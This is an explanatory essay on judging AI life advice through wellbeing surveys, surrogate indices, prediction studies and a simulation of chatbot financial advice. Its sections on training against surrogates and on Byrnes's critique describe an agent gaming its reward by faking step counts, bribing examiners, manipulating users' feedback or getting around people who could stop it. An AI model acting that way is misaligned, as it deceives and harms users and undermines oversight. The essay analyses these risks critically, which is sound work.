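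The likely causes of the pattern matter more for advice than its exact size. People can often repair a mistaken action. If Ana hates nursing, she can go back to accounting. If she stays in accounting and regrets it, she may imagine the nursing career as better than it would have been. At 44, she may also see the worries that kept her from applying as trivial, although the lost pay and night shifts would have been real drawbacks at 34. Her regret would then be poor evidence that nursing would have suited her. An adviser trained on regrets reported after a week might be slightly too cautious, while one trained on regrets reported ten years later could be too ready to recommend a big change.

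### Which value matters

In the 1990s, Kahneman argued that experienced value should be the standard. How well a period went is then the sum of its moments, each weighted by how long it lasted, a measure he called "objective happiness". The main argument for this standard is that people who rely on memory can make clear mistakes, such as choosing an extra minute of pain that nobody would want for its own sake if asked in advance. People also spend far more time living through a period than looking back on it.

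An adviser that took this view would ask how nurses and accountants feel hour by hour, and pay close attention to anything that fills many hours, such as paperwork or poor sleep after night shifts. A moving farewell from a patient would count for the few minutes it lasted and for any pleasure Ana later took in remembering it. Using the invented figures, the adviser would tell her to stay in accounting, because it scores 6 and nursing scores 5.5.

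Many people would find that advice strange if Ana said she would rather be tired and useful than comfortable. This is the main argument for overall evaluation. Replication Index, a psychology blog, summarises an article arguing that questions about life satisfaction let people judge their lives by their own criteria. Measures of feeling, by contrast, are based on hedonism, the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant feelings make a life go well or badly. Giving some moments more weight than others need not be a mistake either. Fredrickson suggests that moments dominate memory when people learn a lot about themselves from them. If Ana learned on her first night in charge of a ward that she could cope, she may have good reason to give that night more weight than a hundred uneventful shifts.

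An adviser that accepted this argument would ask how satisfied nurses are with their lives, preferably nurses who want the same things as Ana, and would probably recommend retraining. But Ana's evaluation at 44 would depend partly on her memory, which neglects how long experiences lasted, and on her wish to defend her choice. It would also reflect the standards she held by then. Whether being glad later can justify a choice is a separate problem. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman later moved to a mixed view that counts both experience and people's own evaluations.

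A more sceptical position is that neither measure settles what is good for a person. Cognitive Wonderland's *Life's Value and Memory's Imperfections* argues that, because memory is faulty and people judge by rough shortcuts, nobody is especially well placed to say what a life was worth. Some philosophers go further and hold that a life can go worse than it feels and worse than the person believes. Suppose Ana becomes a nurse to help people, and spends ten happy years giving a treatment that, unknown to her, does patients no good. Her momentary ratings and her rating at 44 would both be high. Yet she would have failed to help those patients, which was what she wanted most, and she would surely say so if she found out.

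This position requires someone to decide what else counts, and an adviser with its own list of what makes a life good could easily impose it on Ana. That risk is smaller if the list comes from her. Her adviser could ask what she hopes to get from nursing, then check whether the job provides it, for example by finding out how much of a shift nurses spend with patients. On this view, the 5.5 and the 7 in the invented figures are both evidence about how her life as a nurse would go, and the difference between them is a reason to find out what caused it.

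## What long-running wellbeing surveys can tell an adviser

Household panels are surveys that interview the same people year after year, so some are interviewed both before and after they marry, lose a job or fall ill. Nobody can collect ratings from Ana's own future, but an adviser could use these panels to find out how satisfied other people usually are one year or five years after a similar change. The averages are informative about several events, but much less informative about how a decision will turn out for one person.

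### What the panels record

The German Socio-Economic Panel began in 1984. According to *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), it records each period of work, with the occupation and rank, along with qualifications, marriages, separations, births, income, and diagnoses such as cancer or diabetes. Every year, participants also rate how satisfied they are with their life, all things considered, from 0 to 10. The British Household Panel Survey, which ran from 1991 to 2008, used a scale from 1 to 7 and added the GHQ-12, a set of twelve questions on matters such as strain, lost sleep and confidence. The Australian panel, HILDA, uses the 0 to 10 scale and covers family, education, work and income (*Hope and the Life Course*).

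These life satisfaction questions ask for a single overall judgement, unlike the repeated mood ratings used to measure experienced value. According to *The increasing cost of happiness*, HILDA also asks nine questions that fall between the two, about how often in the past four weeks people felt, for example, worn out or full of life. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries that issues guidelines for such surveys, treats a sense of worth, meaning and purpose as a third component, separate from life evaluation and feelings. A nurse who finds her shifts exhausting but worthwhile might score low on feelings and high on purpose, and her life satisfaction could still match that of an accountant who is comfortable and slightly bored. An adviser that saw only life satisfaction scores would miss the difference between these two lives, which is what Ana most needs to know.

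### Comparing people with their own earlier years

Married people are more satisfied than single people on average, but this is partly because satisfied people are more likely to marry. A fixed-effects model deals with this by comparing each person with themselves in other years. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, used the following equation, written here for any event E:

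LS_it = α_i + β′X_it + θ_0 E_0,it + θ_1 E_1,it + … + θ_5 E_5,it + ε_it

LS_it is the life satisfaction of person i in year t. The fixed effect, α_i, is that person's usual level, which captures everything about them that stays constant, such as a cheerful temperament or a habit of giving high scores. X_it stands for other changing circumstances, such as health and income, and ε_it is whatever remains unexplained. E_0 equals 1 in the first year after the event and 0 otherwise, E_1 equals 1 in the second year, and so on, with E_5 covering five years or more. Each θ is the average change in life satisfaction that long after the event. If the θs stay about the same, people have not adapted, and if the later ones shrink to zero, they have adapted completely.

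Suppose one person usually scores 8 on a wellbeing survey and rises to 8.3 after marrying, while another stays single and scores 6 throughout. An adviser that compared the two people would attribute 2.3 points to marriage, but if it compared the first person's scores before and after marrying, it would attribute 0.3.

### Which effects fade

Clark and colleagues applied this method to more than 130,000 yearly interviews in western Germany between 1984 and 2003. The table shows their estimates in points on the 0 to 10 scale, for men and then for women.

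| Event | Year before | First year | Third year | After five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | +0.32 / +0.20 | +0.31 / +0.39 | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 |
| Divorce | −0.49 / −0.02 | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.21 / −0.05 | +0.56 / +0.30 |
| Death of spouse | −0.14 / −0.53 | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | +0.31 / +0.32 |
| Birth of a child | +0.10 / +0.20 | +0.06 / +0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 |
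| Layoff | −0.16 / −0.14 | −0.25 / −0.14 | +0.01 / +0.08 | +0.06 / 0.00 |
| Unemployment | −0.27 / −0.23 | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 |

Among people who stayed married, the gain in satisfaction from marriage had disappeared by the third year. Parents were slightly less satisfied than usual when their child was two or three. Being laid off and being unemployed had very different effects, presumably because many people who are laid off find another job. The unemployment figures cover people who were still out of work, and the men among them hardly adapted. The long-term figure for women is uncertain because it rests on only 33 interviews.

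The lasting effect of unemployment is probably the most useful result for career advice. If Ana retrained and then could not find work, she should not count on getting used to it. But the panel result covers only unemployment, so it doesn't show whether people adapt to a job they dislike.

Poor health also matters a good deal. In the same German data, people scored 0.8 to 0.9 lower in years when they had major health problems than in years when they had none. *Back to Baseline in Britain* (Clark and Georgellis, 2012) reports that Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee followed people who became disabled and found that their life satisfaction recovered considerably but did not return to its earlier level.

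Clark and Georgellis repeated the German analysis with the British panel and found much the same pattern, including the lasting effect of unemployment on men. They also corrected a mistake in the German study, which had estimated the years before an event separately from the years after it, then plotted both on one graph as though they had the same baseline. For divorce, this makes the later years look better than they should, because the "normal" years used for comparison include the last unhappy years of the marriage. When Clark and Georgellis estimated all the years together, the long-term gain from divorce in Britain was no longer distinguishable from zero, although people were still more satisfied than in the four years before the divorce.

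In Australia, Paul Frijters and colleagues found that the effects of all the events they studied were smaller after two years, and many were close to zero. A Korean study found a lasting gain from marriage for men, so adaptation may depend on the country.

Some of the findings also depend on the method. In a draft of the German study, Clark, Diener and colleagues (2006) concluded that people adapt only partly to marriage, but in the published version they could not rule out complete adaptation. Richard Lucas, a co-author, had applied a different statistical model to the same panel and found only partial recovery from divorce. A meta-analysis cited in *Predicting wellbeing over one year* found that having children, like unemployment, can have lasting effects, and that only some people adapt. An adviser can be fairly confident that long unemployment lowers wellbeing and that the initial boost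 from marriage fades, but less confident about divorce and parenthood.

### Why these are not effects of choosing

The fixed effect removes only what stays constant about a person, so it does not remove a change that began before the event and helped to cause it. In Germany, men's satisfaction was already below normal four years before their divorce, and women's was lowest between one and two years before. An unhappy marriage probably caused both the low scores and the divorce. Clark and Georgellis acknowledge that "anticipation" is a loose term for such early changes, since low wellbeing may itself lead to the event.

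Ana's case shows how this could mislead an adviser. Suppose she usually scores 7, drops to 5 during a miserable year at her firm, applies to nursing school, and is back at 7 two years later. An adviser who compared that score with the year before she applied would credit retraining with 2 points. But if she was miserable because of a manager who has since left, she might have returned to 7 as an accountant too. Using all her earlier years as the baseline would reduce this error, but it still wouldn't show what her scores would have been had she stayed.

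People who make a change also differ from those who consider it and decide against it. Couples who divorce may well be those with the most to gain, so their later recovery is weak evidence of how an undecided couple would fare after divorcing. An undecided person needs evidence from other undecided people, some of whom made the change for reasons unrelated to how much they stood to gain.

### A coin toss

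To get such evidence, Steven Levitt, an economist at the University of Chicago, used his website to invite people who could not make up their minds to toss a virtual coin. Their questions ranged from whether to divorce to whether to change hair colour, according to *To Change, or Not to Change?* (2016), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research. People tossed the coin more than 20,000 times, and Levitt surveyed them afterwards.

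*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2021) reports on people who used a coin toss to help them decide whether to make a change, with heads meaning change. On important questions, such as whether to leave a job or a partner, those who made the change were substantially happier months later than those who did not, but people who are doing well may find it easier to change. Comparing people who got heads with people who got tails is more informative, because only chance separated them. Those who got heads were more likely to make the change, and six months later they were happier and more satisfied with their decision.

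Many participants ignored the coin, so the difference between heads and tails understates the effect on those who obeyed it. Suppose that heads raises the share of people who quit their job by 25 percentage points, and that the heads group is 0.5 points happier on average. If the coin affects happiness only by changing decisions, then each person it swayed gained

0.5 / 0.25 = 2 points

Dividing by 0.25 also quadruples any error in the 0.5, whether it came from chance or from who answered the survey. The coin might affect happiness in other ways too. For example, someone who gets heads and stays put may feel that they lost their nerve.

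Standard economic theory would not predict Levitt's result. *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) explains that people who are truly undecided should be about equally happy on average whichever option they take. If they are happier after changing, they must have been too cautious. Levitt suggests choosing the change when you cannot decide, as a rule of thumb.

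For Ana, who has been undecided for two years, this is the most relevant evidence in the surveys, and it favours nursing school. But the participants had volunteered to let a coin influence their lives, they knew how it had landed, and they reported their own happiness. Six months is also too short to judge a decision like hers, because she would still be a student, whereas someone who leaves a bad job may feel better right away. And the finding is an average over people who were swayed by the coin, some of whom were probably worse off for it.

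### What an average hides

Suppose a change raises life satisfaction by 0.3 points on average, about as much as the first year of marriage, but the effect differs between people with a standard deviation of 1.2. If the effects follow a normal distribution, the share of people made worse off is

P(effect < 0) = Φ((0 − 0.3) / 1.2) = Φ(−0.25) ≈ 0.40

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. So the change is good on average, yet it harms two people in five. About 14% lose more than a full point, and about 28% gain more than a point. A larger survey would measure the 0.3 more precisely without changing any of these shares.

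The 1.2 is an assumption. Measuring how much the effect varies between people would require knowing how each person would have scored without the event, which nobody can observe. People's scores do differ widely after an event, but some of that variation would have occurred anyway. An adviser that quotes the average effect should therefore say that the spread around it is unknown and may be large.

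The average would still be enough if the change helped nearly everyone. Nobody can predict which smokers will develop lung cancer, but advising all of them to stop is sound. But retraining as a nurse suits some people and not others, so an adviser would have to predict who will benefit in order to recommend it to the right people.

### How well models predict individual lives

The best-known test of such predictions is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. It used a study of more than 4,200 American families who had a child around 2000. Researchers received data from the child's birth to age 9 and tried to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether a parent had been laid off. The organisers scored the predictions by R²:

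R² = 1 − (squared errors of the model) / (squared errors from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone scores 0. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the best results from 160 submitted models as 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. Even at 0.23, the typical error is only about 12% smaller than from predicting the average. The winning models did only modestly better than a simple regression on four variables an expert chose.

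The six outcomes the organisers picked might have been unusually difficult to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, tried 484 outcomes from the same study, with up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average. Height (0.62) and household income (0.53) were much easier to predict. The median was 0.11 for outcomes that concerned only a parent and 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager, which is slightly encouraging for advice to adults. But the complex models improved on the R² of a single-variable model by a median of 0.01.

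Those were standard machine-learning methods, and newer ones may do better. Liu and colleagues trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in the German panel. Given part of a person's history, it predicted the type of the next event correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best conventional model. The gap was much wider for predicting both the event and the age at which it happened, with 35.3% correct against 15.0%. However, the model produces one future for each person, with no reliable estimate of how likely it is. Liu and colleagues consider such estimates essential before anyone uses the model for individuals. An adviser that told Ana she would start a nursing job at 38 would need to say whether the chance was 90% or 20%.

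More data and newer methods have not always helped. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Entrants used either a survey, with fewer than a thousand people to train on, or government records covering about 4 million. Models were scored on F1, which combines the share of births that were predicted with the share of predicted births that occurred. The best survey model scored 0.76 and the best records model 0.59. Births were more common in the survey sample, which raises the survey model's score, but the records model did no better when both made predictions for the same people. A fine-tuned language model and another advanced model that used the records both scored 0.57. Random variation in conception and pregnancy would limit even an ideal model that used the survey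 to a score somewhere between 0.86 and 0.94.

A prediction based only on people's answers about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64, higher than most of the submitted survey models. The records contain decades of data about income, housing and family, but not about what people want, which a chatbot can ask them. Knowing what Ana intends should help an adviser predict whether she will apply, but not whether she will be glad she did.

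Other recent results are mixed. Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, trained a model on written summaries of 6 million Dutch lives, and it predicted births better than a simple demographic benchmark. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment did. But *Flattening Sociological Reasoning in LLMs in Life Outcome Inference* found that three reasoning models, asked to predict how far people in the Fragile Families study had got in education by age 22, guessed typical results too often and underestimated how many people's education would differ greatly from their parents'. An adviser with the same tendency would be least reliable for people who are about to do something unusual for their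 background.

Life satisfaction is also hard to predict. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, used data on more than a million people in Germany, Britain and the United States. With the usual variables, such as age, health and income, their models reached an R² between 0.10 and 0.14. With everything in the surveys, including personality in two of the three countries, the best reached about 0.30. Because people's answers vary somewhat from one occasion to the next, that is about half of what any model could achieve. These models predicted satisfaction at the time of the survey, and predicting it ten years ahead is presumably harder.

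In the earlier example, 40% of people are worse off after the change. Suppose Ana looks unusually well suited to it, with a predicted benefit one standard deviation above the average prediction. If the predictions explain 3% of the differences in benefit, her chance of being worse off is still about 33%. If they explain 30%, it falls to 17%. Predictions that good would be valuable to her, but no panel study has shown that a model can predict the benefit of a decision that well, which is a different task from predicting how satisfied someone will be.

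### What the scores mean

All of these results depend on people's answers to the survey question meaning the same thing over time. As with patients' ratings of life with a disability, a score may return to its old level because people have changed how they use the scale, and the panels can't rule this out directly. The British finding that the GHQ-12 shows similar patterns is somewhat reassuring, because it asks about specific matters such as sleep and strain. But it asks people to compare the past few weeks with what is "usual" for them, and after several bad years, feeling bad may be usual. The results on unemployment are probably better evidence, because if people simply adjusted the scale to whatever life they had, their scores would recover during long unemployment too.

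A second objection is that averaging treats the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 8 to 9, though the people answering may not. If two accountants both answer 6, while one nurse answers 3 and another 8, the accountants have the higher average, 6 against 5.5. Squaring each answer keeps all the answers in the same order but makes the steps near the top larger. The nurses then have the higher average, 36.5 against 36.

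*The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) shows that this problem is general. Each survey answer covers a range of underlying happiness, and in large samples the estimated distributions of two groups almost always cross, so some way of converting answers into numbers will reverse the groups' ranking. For instance, the estimated effect on happiness of a US programme that helped poor families move to better neighbourhoods depends on whether happiness follows a normal distribution or one with a long upper tail. Bond and Lang reversed standard results in nine prominent areas of happiness research using conversions they considered plausible.

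*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) examines how much this matters in practice. Much depends on how strange a conversion has to be before it reverses a result. Squaring the answers makes the step from 9 to 10 nineteen times as large as the step from 0 to 1, which few people would recognise as what they meant. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) mentions earlier evidence that people use such scales as if the steps were roughly equal. Clark and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the answers sorted into two groups, 0 to 7 and 8 to 10, which does not require equal steps, and found very similar patterns. That is helpful but not decisive, since a different dividing line might have given a different result.

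These replies make it unlikely that the large effects, such as the loss from unemployment, are artifacts of the scale. Small differences between groups are much less reliable. If nurses averaged 7.2 and accountants 7.1, the order could easily depend on the conversion. Instead of averages, an adviser could tell Ana what share of each group answers 8 or more and what share answers 4 or less. She could then decide how much a small chance of misery should count against a good chance of contentment. Even comparing these shares requires assuming that nurses and accountants mean the same thing by an 8, and Bond and Lang's tests consistently rejected the assumption that different groups use the scale in the same way.

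## Early measures that stand in for distant outcomes

Panel surveys link people's circumstances in one year to how satisfied they are many years later. A developer could use that link to judge new advice without waiting for its late results. The developer would measure something earlier, such as Ana's job satisfaction or her debts, and use it to estimate how she would say her life has gone when she is 44. Such an early measurement is called a surrogate. Doctors have long relied on surrogates, for instance when they judge a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, before anyone knows whether patients live longer.

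### How a surrogate index works

A single early measure rarely captures everything that matters later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. The older set contains early measures and the late outcome, but no information about who received the advice. The newer set comes from an experiment, which shows who received the advice and what their early measures were, but has not run long enough to show the outcome. The method has four steps:

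1. In the older data, estimate how the early measures predict the late outcome. This prediction is the surrogate index.
2. In the new experiment, give the advice to some people at random and record everyone's early measures.
3. Use the index to predict each participant's late outcome.
4. Compare the average prediction for people who received the advice with the average for those who did not.

If the index is a simple weighted sum, the estimate is

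late effect = w_1 × (effect on measure 1) + w_2 × (effect on measure 2) + …

Suppose a developer tests a chatbot's advice on people who are thinking of changing jobs. In the older data, each extra point of job satisfaction after one year goes with 0.3 more points of life satisfaction after ten years, and each extra unit of debt (say, a year's pay) goes with 0.2 fewer. In the experiment, the advice raises job satisfaction by 1 point and debt by 0.5 units. The index then predicts a gain:

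0.3 × 1 + (−0.2) × 0.5 = +0.2

But many of the new jobs involve shift work, and people lose touch with their friends, which costs them 0.4 points by the tenth year. Nobody measured friendships, so the true effect is

0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2

and the developer would approve advice that leaves people worse off.

This example violates the assumption that Athey and colleagues call surrogacy, which is that the advice affects the late outcome only through the early measures. Under surrogacy, people with the same early measures and the same background must have the same late outcomes on average, whether or not they received the advice. The method also assumes comparability, which is that the relationship in the older data still holds for the people in the new experiment. If interest rates had risen and each unit of debt now lowered the late outcome by 0.8 points instead of 0.2, the true effect would be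 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, even if everyone kept their friends. The remaining assumption, that the experiment compares similar people, is easy to satisfy by assigning the advice at random.

Adding measures makes surrogacy more plausible, and a question about friendships would have revealed the harm here. But adding measures may not help when something else influences both the early measures and the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can then fail even if the early measures capture every effect of the treatment. Cheerful people, for example, tend to like their jobs after one year and their lives after ten. If cheerfulness accounted for 0.2 of the 0.3 weight on job satisfaction, raising job satisfaction by a point would add only 0.1, and the debt would cancel that gain. *The Proximal Surrogate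 Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for such cases.

### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, 4,405 people had been randomly assigned to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed their employment and earnings for nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside the later Riverside results and tried to predict them from the early ones. They estimated the index's weights from data on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been in the programme there.

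| | Effect on employment rate (percentage points) | Effect on quarterly earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Actual average over nine years | 6.4 | $249 |
| Index from the first quarter | 1.1 | $42 |
| Index from the first six quarters | 6.1 | $239 |
| Average effect in the first six quarters | 11.7 | $327 |

With a year and a half of data, the index came very close to the nine-year result. The programme's benefits faded, so assuming that the early effect persisted would have nearly doubled the employment estimate. The result is more impressive because Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, while the other sites put more emphasis on training.

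The test was also fairly easy, because the early measures were mostly employment and earnings, the same things as the late outcome, and the first six quarters are part of the nine-year average. The researchers also needed the late results to tell that six quarters were enough and one was not. Even with six quarters, a statistical test rejected the assumption that the sites were comparable, though the difference between them was only about one percentage point. Most of the index's apparent precision comes from the surrogacy assumption, since without it the same early data are compatible with any effect on employment between −18.6 and +12.4 points.

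Athey and colleagues suggest building a public library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. It could eventually cover retraining programmes like Ana's, at least for employment and pay. Nobody has shown that a few early measures can predict how advice affects people's satisfaction with their lives ten years later.

### A surrogate that hid deaths

People whose hearts produce many extra beats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats and expected the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did. It enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed in a preliminary phase, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo.

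Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on matching placebos (3.5%). Judged by the surrogate, a count of extra heartbeats, treatment had worked in all of these patients. The drugs probably killed some patients by disturbing the heart's rhythm in ways the count did not capture. Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where an early measure gives the wrong direction for the late effect.

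The extra beats did predict death in patients who had not taken the drugs. Similarly, people who have few doubts a year after changing careers may well do better later, because the work suits them. A chatbot that talked people out of their doubts would improve that measure without making the work suit them any better.

### Proxies on online platforms

Video services and social networks routinely use surrogates, though over months rather than decades. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. Platforms typically run experiments for three days to three months, but want to know the effects over a quarter or a year. A typical task is to use a week of clicks, likes and return visits to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users in six months. Sigerson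 and colleagues note that chatbot developers may face a similar task when they change a model or its standing instructions.

The experts were fairly reassuring about these predictions. Most thought that effects seldom change direction over time. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks would have led to the same decision as the results after two months 95% of the time. Complicated indices were often no better than the early version of the target itself, such as the number of daily users so far. The exceptions mostly involved prices, aggressive charging in games, and changes to the quality of content:

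| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook switched off some filters against clickbait and other poor content for a random group | More activity after one month | Less activity after two years |
| Facebook sent people only relevant notifications | Less time spent on the site | More time spent after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |

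Like clickbait, flattering advice pleases people at first and disappoints them later. People's early reactions may therefore reverse more often with life advice than with the average change to a website.

These platforms also have an easier task, because they try to predict use and revenue, which a company can count. The experts' confidence is not evidence that early clicks can predict long-term satisfaction.

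The experts also preferred weights from past experiments to weights from comparisons between users, because people with more free time, for instance, use a service more both now and later. In a 21-month experiment with advertising on the radio service Pandora, methods that relied on such comparisons were often biased and sometimes got the direction of the effect wrong. However, learning weights only from experiments requires at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the index. For five early measures of a career, a developer would need at least five experiments that had each run for about ten years. Until those exist, developers have to get the weights from sources such as panel data, which have the same problem as comparisons between users.

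### Training a model to raise a surrogate

An index that is good enough for evaluating advice may still be unsafe as a training target because of Goodhart's law. Training selects for whatever advice scores highest, which can break the assumptions behind the index.

Athey and colleagues illustrate this with advertising. If a company's older adverts were informative, people who clicked on them were often interested in the product, so clicks predicted sales. Clickbait gets more clicks without making anyone more interested, so an index based on clicks would wrongly predict more sales. Sigerson and colleagues describe a similar problem, which one expert called "metric gaming". If people who are active on the seventh day tend to be active on the sixtieth, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on the seventh day would rise, but it would no longer predict activity on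 the sixtieth as it had before.

Suppose a chatbot that gives life advice can raise people's job satisfaction after a year in two ways. Helping them find work that suits them raises it by 1 point, and the index correctly predicts a long-term gain of 0.3. Persuading them to expect less from any job raises it by 2 points, and the index predicts a gain of 0.6, but there is no lasting benefit. The index would have looked accurate if few people in the older data had lowered their expectations, but training would still push the chatbot towards persuading people to lower theirs. Training also wouldn't penalize harms that the index leaves out, so the chatbot could cause people to lose more friendships than before without its reward falling.

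Optimising an index can work. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used one to choose a targeting policy meant to raise revenue over 18 months. A policy chosen by revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy. The policy based on the index did better, and according to Sigerson and colleagues its results were similar to those of a policy based on actual long-term revenue, though the comparison had little statistical power. But a targeting policy only decides who gets which treatment, whereas a chatbot can write almost anything, so it has many more ways to raise an index without achieving what the index is meant to predict.

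A developer could reduce this risk by training on some early measures and using others only as checks. If job satisfaction rose in training while friendships, sleep and savings got worse, something would probably be wrong. The workshop's experts also thought that even a few long experiments could show whether an index was working, and that nothing could replace such experiments.

### Agents that learn from measured effects

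An AI system can also keep measuring what happens for as long as it works with someone. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes agents that learn this way over months or years. Silver and Sutton object to training on "human prejudgement", in which an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, because an agent trained that way can't discover strategies that experts underrate. They want rewards to come from the world instead. A health agent could earn reward for changes in the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor for exam results. People's own reports can also be used if they describe a consequence, such as how tired an exercise left them, rather than whether the exercise plan looks good.

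Such an agent could recommend steps that bring no immediate benefit, or even cause a temporary loss, if they help in the long run. Silver and Sutton suggest calculating the reward with a neural network that takes in the user's goal and the measurements and produces a single number. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would then gradually change how the network combines them.

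This network would do much the same job as a surrogate index, but its weights would come from the user's feedback along the way rather than from data on other people's outcomes. Suppose an agent coaching Ana through nursing school earned reward for her exam marks and hours of sleep. If she was slowly losing her friends and had not noticed, neither the measurements nor her feedback would correct the reward. The proposal suits fitness and language learning much better, since useful measurements arrive within weeks and the user can judge them.

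Byrnes (2025) raises a more serious objection in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, arguing that a powerful agent could raise any such reward in ways its designers never wanted. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. It could bribe or threaten the examiner to improve a Spanish exam result. Adding the user's feedback does not help, because the agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback. Adjusting the combination of measurements does not help either if every available combination rewards some dangerous plan.

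Most of these plans require an agent that can act in the world and get around the people who might stop it. Byrnes is writing about future systems, and thinks the kind manner of today's chatbots is reasonably good evidence that they are not hiding hostile aims. But a chatbot that can only talk could still suggest an easier exam, or convince Ana that she is happier than she is.

Byrnes expects that developers can handle such behaviour for a while by watching what an agent does and changing the reward. This works when problems show up quickly. If an agent's reward depended on how a career turned out, a single round of correction could take ten years.

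Rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, would make drastic plans less attractive. Byrnes points out that it would also give up the agent's ability to make good long-term plans, which is a large part of what Silver and Sutton hope for. Critics of training on immediate approval can easily overlook the first effect. A system trained only on quick judgements may flatter people, but it has less incentive to steer their lives for years in pursuit of a reward.

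### Scoring advice against a theory

In personal finance, researchers can judge advice without waiting for its results or relying on surrogates, because economists have a theory of how people should save and invest over a lifetime. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) used this theory to assess GPT-5.2 in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing, and kept the requests of 952. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89 who followed the chatbot's advice every year.

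Each simulated year begins with a person's age, income, job status and savings. The researchers pick a request from a survey participant in a similar situation, insert the simulated person's figures and send it to GPT-5.2. A second model converts the reply into dollar amounts. In one example, a 26-year-old with $62,223 after tax receives advice that works out to spending $44,378 and saving the rest. The simulation then randomly draws pay changes, job losses and investment returns based on US data, and the next year begins. The consequences of the advice follow from an explicit economic model, whereas developers who simulate hindsight for a chatbot usually have a language model make them up.

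In the theory, people choose how much to spend and how to invest so as to maximise

E[ Σ β^t × c_t^(1−γ) / (1−γ) ]

where E is the expected value and c_t is spending in year t. Here β is the discount factor, and γ stands for the person's aversion to risk. (The researchers also allow for the chance of dying.) Because γ is above 1 for most people, an extra dollar is worth much more in a lean year than in a comfortable one. The theory therefore recommends building up savings and using them to keep spending fairly steady.

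By this standard, the advice was good in broad terms. More than 20% of survey participants in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but nearly everyone who followed the advice in the simulation had more than that by age 30. A third of survey participants owned no shares, while almost everyone in the simulation owned some, mainly through diversified funds. People in the simulation also reduced the proportion of their wealth held in shares after about age 45.

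The advice was worse at responding to events. When a job loss cut income by about half, the chatbot recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, even for people with ample savings. The theory calls for hardly any cut. The chatbot also told retired people to spend too little. More than 98% of its recommended withdrawals were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb. To make the theory match the advice, the researchers had to set β at 1.034, so that spending 30 years from now would count about 2.7 times as much as spending today. When the request set out the person's full situation, β fell to 0.99 and the recommended spending became steadier. Two other models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar advice.

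The method also revealed a bias that user ratings would probably have missed, since neither men nor women would have seen the advice the other group received. The researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to requests that did not mention the writer's sex. Calling the writer a woman lowered the recommended share of diversified equities by 0.54 percentage points, and the share was another 0.96 points lower when a woman had actually written the request.

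A departure from the theory is not always a mistake. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may recommend saving too much because people usually save less than they are told to. Someone might also want to leave money to their children, which the model leaves out, along with housing and insurance. The study shows what would happen if people followed the advice, but does not test whether they do. According to Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Choukhmane thinks even finance still lacks clear benchmarks, especially for how advice should differ between groups of people.

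### Why careers and relationships lack such a theory

Part of Ana's decision does fall within this theory. Suppose she earns $70,000 as an accountant and would earn $80,000 as a nurse, after three years without pay and with fees of $20,000 a year. Retraining would cost her $270,000, and she would need 27 years of the extra $10,000 to recover it, by which time she would be 64. A life-cycle model could refine this estimate by including taxes, interest and the risk of unemployment, and a developer could penalise replies whose estimates were badly wrong.

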